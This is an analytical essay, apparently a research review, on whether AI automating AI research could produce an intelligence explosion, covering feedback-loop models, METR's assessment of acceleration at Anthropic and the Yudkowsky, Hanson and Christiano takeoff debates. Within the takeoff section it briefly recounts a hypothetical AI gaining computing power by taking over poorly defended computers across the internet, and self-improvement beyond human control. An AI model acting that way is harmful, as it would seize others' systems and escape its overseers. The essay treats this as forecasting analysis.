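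There is almost no evidence on how quickly adding more AI researchers stops helping. The closest evidence is a METR experiment, described by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains mostly stopped once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. Human work on the same problem cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and they don't show whether the gains stopped because the agents coordinated poorly or because they ran out of easy ideas. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents this kind of task for a fixed time, which would separate the two explanations.

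### Help from chips and money

The analysis so far assumes a fixed stock of chips. Over several years the stock wouldn't stay fixed, because AI can help design better chips and the income from AI can pay for more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study what happens when research fields improve one another and the resulting economic output pays for further research.

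Feedback loops that would each slow down alone can sustain each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software discoveries by 0.8% and hardware discoveries by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware discoveries by 0.8% and software discoveries by 0.3%. Progress in either field alone would slow, because 0.8 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, discoveries in each speed up by 1.1%, so growth accelerates.

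In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other fields makes growth in the model infinite within six years. They also find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. This is the most direct answer to the weak-links argument, because the slowest tasks hold progress back less and less if AI keeps taking them over quickly.

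However, these loops depend on factories, power stations and investors, so they contribute more to an acceleration lasting years than to one lasting months. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. They also say that AI investment might outgrow what the economy can pay for.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

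Cunningham and colleagues combine most of these pieces in one model, in which algorithmic efficiency and training compute determine how capable AI is. That AI, together with people and compute for experiments, then produces further gains in efficiency. With people and chips held fixed, acceleration is self-sustaining if a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up the discovery of new improvements by more than 1%. A shortage of people, chips or data makes this condition harder to meet by weakening a link in this loop.

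To compare this with data, they rewrite the condition as a product of three terms:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

They set r, the return to research, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI systems on a common scale using their results on many benchmarks. Doubling training compute has come with a rise of about 4.5 points on this index, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same. They have almost no evidence for the middle term, which is how much each extra point raises research effort, so they work out how large it would need to be. Each point must raise research effort by about 15%, so that the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency at least double research effort. Otherwise,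 the next doubling of efficiency will take longer.

Their rough check against experience compares two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort only about 1.5 times, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. Chan and colleagues draw on this work in saying that productivity gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

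The fourfold figure is what the staff reported about themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the gain per point falls from 9% to about 4%. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and the benefit of each point seems to be rising. If the first seven points had brought no gain and the last nine all of it, the recent rate would already be at the threshold.

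The choice of r matters just as much. One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list has efficiency across all stages of development improving tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% a point, which the observed 9% exceeds. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold. The conclusion that feedback is still too weak could therefore change with either input, and only AI companies have the data to estimate them precisely.

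Even if the loop crossed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of the training process than others. Suppose two stages of training each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total compute needed falls only to 55%, and no further improvement to that stage could bring it below 50%. Some parts also have hard limits. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed.

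## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on how strong the loop is. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR study the kind of internal data that estimates of the loop usually lack. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is responsible for most of the speed-up, mainly by assisting people. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

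### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with key staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's list of what the team saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in different areas, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis.

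In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and to say whether the findings depended on the removed information, which they did. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Twice as fast on what scale?

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks, so it can compare models that were tested on different ones. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

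The figure describes points gained per year. If Anthropic's models used to gain a hypothetical 10 points a year, they now gain 19, but that does not make them 1.9 times as capable or useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out that the index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Models learn these tasks fastest, so METR warns that it could be overestimating the acceleration. It adds that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, so the error could be in either direction.

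The confidence interval covers only the statistical noise in one way of doing the calculation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. After weighing all the evidence it saw, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3. The team disagreed about the figure, but most of those who worked on the project think it is "about twice".

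The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are misleading. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of one Anthropic model by Forecasting AI Futures, raises the opposite concern, that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks and so score higher on its own index than on Epoch's.

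The baseline is another reason for caution, because METR suspects that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. With invented numbers again, a rise from 8 points a year to 16 is a doubling, but if the normal pace was 11, then 16 is only about 1.5 times as fast as normal.

METR's figure is higher than the estimate of 1.7 that Anthropic had published in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October. These internal models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and otherwise kept to its old pace, though thezvi remarks that someone looking only at released models could still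 argue this.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

One proposed explanation for the acceleration is more computing power. Forecasting AI Futures suggested that Mythos Preview's jump might have come from an unusually large training run, and that later models might return to a slower pace. METR, which could look at Anthropic's training compute directly, is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute growth contributed to progress both before and after October 2025, but growth at an unchanged rate can't explain why progress got faster.

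This makes the doubling more surprising, as METR acknowledges. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from growing compute and half from better software. If compute keeps contributing at its old pace, software progress has to become three times as fast for the total to double.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase. Without that contribution the pace would be 1.2, so AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. AI already helped a little during the earlier period, so its total effect is probably somewhat larger. METR thinks other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

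Almost all of this speedup comes from AI assisting human researchers. Staff told METR that research goes faster mainly because of this help. They also described "signs of life" in fully autonomous research, which METR expects to matter more soon.

### What the redactions hide

The public can see the index result and its interval, but not the estimates of algorithmic progress, several key intermediate measures, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore can't recompute the 80%, and they have to rely on METR's word on training compute. This lack of access matters more because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have interpreted it differently.

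Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding methods but a weaker one for hiding totals, such as how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising. Still, competitors could learn what is possible even from a total.

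The process also had problems. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. It isn't clear whether the sale would favour a higher or lower estimate of the speedup, since fast progress attracts both investors and regulators.

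The public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out details about how much AI had sped up the company's research. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that its most concrete tests were becoming less able to detect further gains (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR later read, gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one indicator in the private report.

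"Not yet by a factor of two" was therefore defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, reads the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy to mean that the company has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

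### Twelve times as productive, by their own account

In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said on average that AI made them around 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had said about half that.

METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much, since researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments.

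People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. The AI models in the trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. But the programmers were wrong about whether AI helped at all, so a self-reported factor of 12 deserves little weight.

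METR (2026) repeated the trial with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Among the new programmers, the estimated speedup was only about 4%, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. The trial was hard to repeat because the people and tasks that gain the most from AI tend to drop out of an experiment that sometimes forbids it, so the true speedup could be much larger. METR still thinks AI from late 2025 probably did speed programmers up.

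Survey estimates depend on the question. When METR (2026) asked people how much faster AI made them, the median answer was 3 times, but when it asked about the value of their work, the median was only 1.4 to 2 times. The gap makes sense if AI helps most with tasks of little value. For example, someone who can now make ten charts in the time one used to take will make more charts, but the first probably provides most of the value.

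In Anthropic's more formal survey, of 130 employees in March 2026, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview made them 4 times as productive, The Decoder reported. Anthropic thought the true number was a bit lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the claim means the company would be just as well off if it lost all AI assistance but its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post calls that very unlikely. METR (2026) had already reviewed an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, among other problems.

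### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026. By the second quarter of that year, each engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in the years before AI agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

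Researchers also choose questions, read results and talk to each other, so their overall output may not rise as much as the amount of code they produce, even if the new code is as good as the old. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, considered an eightfold increase in code at constant quality and found that a person's overall output more than doubles in every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

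A simple version of this calculation shows why eight times as much code raises a researcher's output by less than eight times. Suppose output depends on code and on everything else, and code has a weight c equal to the share of the job that coding used to take up. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^c, or about 2.8 if coding was half the job.

The company's research effort grows by less again, because it also depends on compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving compute two-thirds of the weight, which leaves one-third for people. With no extra chips, the results are as follows:

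| Share of the job that was coding | Researcher's output | Company's research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 75% | 4.8 times | 1.7 times |

So research could go only 20% faster even with eight times as much code. All three results are well short of the threefold speed-up in software that the earlier illustration required. Either AI helps with much more than code, or compute limits research less than these weights imply, or METR's estimate of the overall acceleration is too high. AI does help with more than code. For instance, it can find ways to run experiments on fewer chips, which loosens the constraint that the last column assumes.

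Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast as the original in April 2026. Experts have presumably spent years optimizing most real training code already, so it has much less room for improvement. If a laboratory could speed up all its training as much as this test code, progress would be far faster than METR found.

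### Who leads the work?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

AI's share of the work has risen steeply, but that share doesn't measure how much faster research is going. Even if AI did that 26% instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast if the other 74% took people as long as before. For research to go nearly twice as fast, AI must also be speeding up the work that people lead, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR.

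In September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. Such a system is still useful, but OpenAI can't run thousands of copies without thousands of people to help them.

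Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran an outside test of autonomous research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and Anthropic has since trained newer models. Still, the results suggest that in mid-2026 engineering was no longer the hard part of open-ended research.

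METR's time horizons, the task lengths that Tadepalli used, might seem a better test of autonomy. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR built the scale by combining three sets of tasks, from software steps lasting a few seconds to research problems that experts can spend eight hours on. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the 2026 version of the test, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

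These horizons can no longer show whether progress is accelerating, because METR has too few long tasks to measure the newest models. It put Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The headline horizon is also the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. A researcher who gives it five-hour tasks therefore still has to find out which results are wrong.

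### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The technology writer Ramez Naam published a sceptical analysis, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), six weeks before METR's assessment. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, but he doubts that even a fully autonomous self-improvement loop would run away. He estimates from current data that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

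He argues that AI is already superhuman in some narrow areas, but that real AI research is harder than any benchmark. He says progress on real research looks nothing like METR's time horizons or the steep curves in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of a fast takeoff. In his reading, OpenAI's results on real research tasks have stayed flat.

He also argues that impressive gains bring sharply diminishing returns. Anthropic's figures fit this well: a 52-fold gain on a test of training code, eight times as much merged code, and models improving perhaps twice as fast.

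Naam also argues that ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, and developers may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down. If so, AI could make every researcher several times as productive without accelerating progress. Naam saw no signs of acceleration in the data available in September, and he takes OpenAI's data as further evidence that the loop is weak.

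Suppose the feedback loop is weak, with only a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Doubling the efficiency of AI software would then speed up the discovery of further improvements by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%. The next doubling requires twice as much improvement, so it would take about 1.7 times as long unless people added staff and chips. AI would still help, but most of the progress would come from those outside inputs.

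Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, says he could be the next to do so, and asks for better data.

METR's assessment came six weeks later, and it contradicts him most directly on acceleration. METR found that progress at Anthropic has sped up, probably by a lot, when unreleased models are included. The assessment also weakens his point about resources, since training compute grew no faster than before. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress within twelve months, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

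His central claim, that the loop can't yet sustain itself, still holds. The pace of progress doubled, but the AI itself also improved a great deal that year. If software efficiency used to triple every year, two years' worth of progress is a ninefold gain, or about 3.2 doublings. On METR's guess about AI's share, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is just under 0.8 of a doubling. So each doubling in efficiency brought only about a quarter of a doubling in speed, and a self-sustaining loop needs a full one.

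That is slightly above the top of Naam's range. The rough check by Cunningham and colleagues gives a little over half of the required strength. The figure of a quarter is an average, like theirs, so it could understate what the latest models contribute. METR sees a significant risk that further progress will bring even faster acceleration.

Naam's doubts about real research also remain, because METR's result concerns well-specified tasks and METR is unsure how far the acceleration carries over to broader and vaguer ones. The rejected results in the study by Kirgis and colleagues support these doubts.

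The public data still look closer to his picture than to METR's. On Epoch's own index, which covers released models from all developers, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between August 2025 and September 2026, it rose from 150 (GPT-5) to 167 (GPT-6 Astra), or about 16 points a year. That is only slightly faster, whereas METR finds a doubling at Anthropic over the same period.

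The two results can both be right. Epoch's index follows whichever developer is ahead, so Anthropic could speed up for months while catching up without affecting the top score. Epoch also can't test unreleased models. Its index also sped up in about April 2024. METR's baseline begins at almost the same time, so METR's doubling would come on top of that earlier gain. If the acceleration at Anthropic is real and other developers share even part of it, Epoch's index should climb noticeably faster as models like Anthropic's internal ones are released. At METR's all-developer figure of 1.4, the index would gain about 20 points a year.

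## Would the rise be sudden or gradual?

Two takeoffs of the same length can differ greatly in how steadily AI improves. AI could go from human level to far beyond it in five years by improving steadily, or it could improve slowly for four and a half years and make most of the gain in the last six months. The second course would give people much less warning. Such a jump is usually called a discontinuity, a gain that would have taken many years at the earlier pace but arrives almost at once.

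Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later argued for a gradual rise. The two sides disagree about whether ability has thresholds, whether one project can keep a lead over the others, and how far speed inside a laboratory carries over to the rest of the world.

### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a jump is human evolution. By his figures, humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains about three times as large as those of a typical primate their size, yet only humans build nuclear plants. He also argues that if intelligence became steeply harder to improve as it rose, evolution should have taken far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not need even ten times as long. He admits that this version of the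 argument is heavily oversimplified.

Yudkowsky's post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes how steady effort could produce such a leap. One improvement can lead to another. He guesses that modelling other minds helped our ancestors model their own, that this made language possible, and that language brought politics and more pressure to outwit each other. Natural selection did not have to speed up for this to happen. A single insight can also make many problems easier to solve, as calculus did. A tiny adjustment can make a self-reinforcing process grow instead of dying out, as happened in Fermi's reactor once each fission caused, on average, more than one further fission.

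An AI could benefit from all of these and could also rewrite the methods it thinks with. People use inventions to make further inventions, but they have not been able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Yudkowsky compares the difference to spending the interest on a bond versus reinvesting it. He expects the largest jump when AI can do AI theory as well as human researchers, because it could then redesign every part of itself.

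*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain takes exponentially more work than the last, so millions of artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one copy would. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up smoothly. In an "intelligence explosion", one system reinvests its gains so quickly that it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

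Yudkowsky thought a smooth rise unlikely because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. The estimates of r make this argument less persuasive than it was in 2008. Many of them are close to 1, and a value slightly above 1 spreads a tenfold speed-up over several years. So a gradual rise doesn't require one exact value of r, and the values that would produce it are well within the range of the data.

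Yudkowsky also argued from the obvious flaws in human thinking. He estimated that the thinking part of science would go at least a thousand times as fast if scientists stopped chasing false leads and clinging to silly ideas. In their published exchange, Hanson replied that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't mean you know how to make a car. Visible flaws in our thinking show that better minds are possible, but not how much work it takes to build one.

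### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes the speed of the rise as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whether from the developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further gain takes. The growth equation has the same form: it divides research labour by the rising difficulty of new ideas. If the system does all the work and recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential.

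The pace would jump only if there were a sudden rise in the effort going into improving AI or a sudden fall in recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. Recalcitrance could collapse if AI lacked only one crucial idea and someone found it. It could also collapse if a system became able to understand everything people have written, since it could then gain a lot of knowledge with little more effort.

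A jump in optimisation power is most likely around what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point at which the system contributes most of the effort to improve itself. Suppose people contribute 100 units of effort and AI contributes 10. If the AI gets ten times as many chips, and its contribution rises in proportion, the total goes from 110 to 200. If AI was already contributing 100, the same increase in chips takes the total from 200 to 1,100. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI gaining computing power by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet. He thought that even 10,000 times the computing power might make it only ten times as effective, but that this could be enough to turn slow self-improvement into an explosion.

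The crossover is hard to locate in a human-assisted loop. METR's guess implies that AI accounts for about 40% of Anthropic's current pace, but a share close to half doesn't mean that the crossover is near. Calculating a share treats human and AI effort as separate amounts that add up, while AI now contributes mostly by helping people. Without those people, the pace might fall almost to zero.

### Can one project pull far ahead?

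Hanson accepts that machines will eventually outperform people at nearly all mental tasks, but he doubts that one small project could get there far ahead of everyone else. He sees "intelligence" as being good at many different tasks, which takes thousands of well-made parts, so there is no single place to improve it. In a passage quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), he says that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference relative to other reasonable choices. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he draws on evidence from other fields, saying that academic progress, judged by citations, does not come in large lumps in any field and that most innovation consists of many little things.

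Muehlhauser quotes Hanson, who finds it implausible that one small AI team would become better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or at innovating. The rest of the world is also innovating as well as it can, and better software helps everyone who has it write more software. A project can keep its improvements to itself so that others can't build on them, but it then gives up the sales income that would pay for its growth.

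Yudkowsky answers that a lead can help a competitor get further ahead. In their 2008 debate, he and Hanson listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the leading competitor and the rest. Unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen it. Leaked information and shared standards narrow it, as does competitors' need for inputs from one another, because the leader's gains then also go to its suppliers. Hanson thinks leaks are the main reason farming and industry spread between groups, whereas the first successful form of life seems to have eliminated all others. Yudkowsky added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its next input, which he considered the most important condition.

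The development of large language models has so far supported Hanson's view that one developer is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest. OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good at mathematics and coding, and published its weights and a description of how it was trained. The leading developers all use transformers, rely on similar chips and train on much of the same text, and their researchers move between companies.

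But neither man came close to predicting how AI would work. Hanson expected progress to require separate improvements to a huge number of parts, and he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Instead, one general method, training a large network to predict text, improved translation, coding and answers to medical questions all at once. Yudkowsky expected deep insights about architecture to matter most. He thought a well-designed mind could learn from a small group of programmer-teachers and, later, from a large pool of electronic data, using fewer computing operations than a human brain. Today's models need enormous amounts of text and computing power, and their developers have thousands of staff, though he could still be right about what a better design would need.

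The essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk made a better prediction, though it disclaimed expertise. It predicted that AI would advance in small steps and spread through society, because computing power is a severe constraint and learning algorithms matter less than the data they learn from.

But all of this evidence comes from years when the loop was weak. A short lead could matter much more if progress accelerated. In the case where progress becomes ten times as fast in 17 months, suppose two laboratories follow that curve four months apart without learning from each other. At the start, the leader's software is less than twice as efficient as its rival's. By month 17, the same four-month lead makes it more than twenty times as efficient. Leaks would shrink the efficiency gap, but they would have to shrink it faster and faster to keep it from growing.

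The leader would also need to avoid interference. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson objected that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping it secret for two years would be difficult but not unprecedented. Today's developers sell their models to the public, so they could not hide that they exist, but they can hide how capable their newest models are, as the redactions in METR's assessment show.

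### Christiano's test

In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argues for a gradual rise without relying on Hanson's picture of thousands of parts. He reasons that a worse version of something is easier to build, so before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect on the world. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world that weaker ones had already transformed. He thinks this applies to self-improvement too, because the weaker system would also improve itself, only more slowly.

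He proposed counting a rise as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At about 3% annual growth, output takes around 23 years to double. Doubling in four years takes an average of 19% a year, though the growth doesn't have to be even. Annual rates of 3%, 3%, 30% and 50% would be enough, but a jump straight from 3% to 100% would not count as slow.

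"Slow" is misleading here because Christiano expected the change to take only a few years, which makes it a moderate takeoff. He stressed that AI would have a larger effect on the world sooner than in the sudden case. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

He answers the argument from evolution by arguing that natural selection favoured apes that survived and reproduced, not apes that were good at science. Chimpanzees are nearly useless as engineers because they were never selected for engineering. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every version useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

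In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replies that evolution wasn't selecting humans for engineering either. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. He concludes that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must bring ability in many fields at once. I see no gap in that inference, but it doesn't establish whether developers will find such a change before less general systems have already had large effects.

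Yudkowsky also rejects the inference that nearly the same technology will have nearly the same effect. He notes that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but those were not machines that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in how well computers played Go. Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule.

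An AI can improve gradually and still become useful suddenly. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. Gradual improvement on single steps can therefore quickly turn an AI that was worthless for the whole job into a useful one.

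Christiano's view that AI would improve gradually has held up well for large language models on broad measures of ability. The best score on Epoch's index has climbed without any leap comparable to the one from apes to humans, and a slightly worse model has usually preceded each leading one by a few months. The climb sped up in 2024, but without a sudden jump.

Usefulness has risen less smoothly. OpenAI had been selling access to closely related models for months when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, but only the chat version suddenly drew a huge number of users. AI's help to engineers likewise went from hard to detect in early 2025 to the probable main cause of Anthropic's faster pace in October 2026. These cases fit Yudkowsky's point about thresholds, but the thresholds were far smaller than the one he had in mind, and crossing them did not put any system's development beyond human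 control.

### Inside the laboratory and outside it

Christiano's test measures the world economy, which may respond to AI much more slowly than AI improves. This possible lag is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing better methods, turning them into products, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work around them. Methods can improve in months, but the speed of the later stages depends on habits, training, law and how much harm mistakes could do.

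Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as their historical example. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and changed how people worked in them. Nearly forty years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear effect on productivity statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, and to do so most slowly where errors are dangerous. They cite a 2024 survey that found about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but there is still a gap between trying a tool and depending on it.

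Yudkowsky's view of AI's early economic effects is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than to Christiano's. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so designing one in an hour would achieve little. He expects world output to stay on trend until an AI can bypass human institutions. But Narayanan and Kapoor infer that society will have decades to adapt, while Yudkowsky infers that the economy will look normal until shortly before a disaster, and ordinary growth figures are compatible with both views.

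Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that a laboratory breakthrough would remake hospitals or construction within a year, but a much weaker reason to doubt a software intelligence explosion. AI companies are the first users of their own systems, and they can put a better coding model to work on its successor without waiting for any other industry. Adoption still matters to them because sales help pay for chips, and because some skills, such as driving safely in traffic, take long experience outside the laboratory. Both limits matter more to a rise lasting years than to one lasting months.

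The economy so far looks the way Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Sales by the leading AI companies have grown very quickly but are still well under 1% of world output, and world growth has shown no clear acceleration. Christiano's test can't be settled until output doubles far faster than it does now. But the doubled pace inside Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI will spread like electricity. It also doesn't match Yudkowsky's picture of a system that suddenly takes over its own improvement, since people still lead most of the research.

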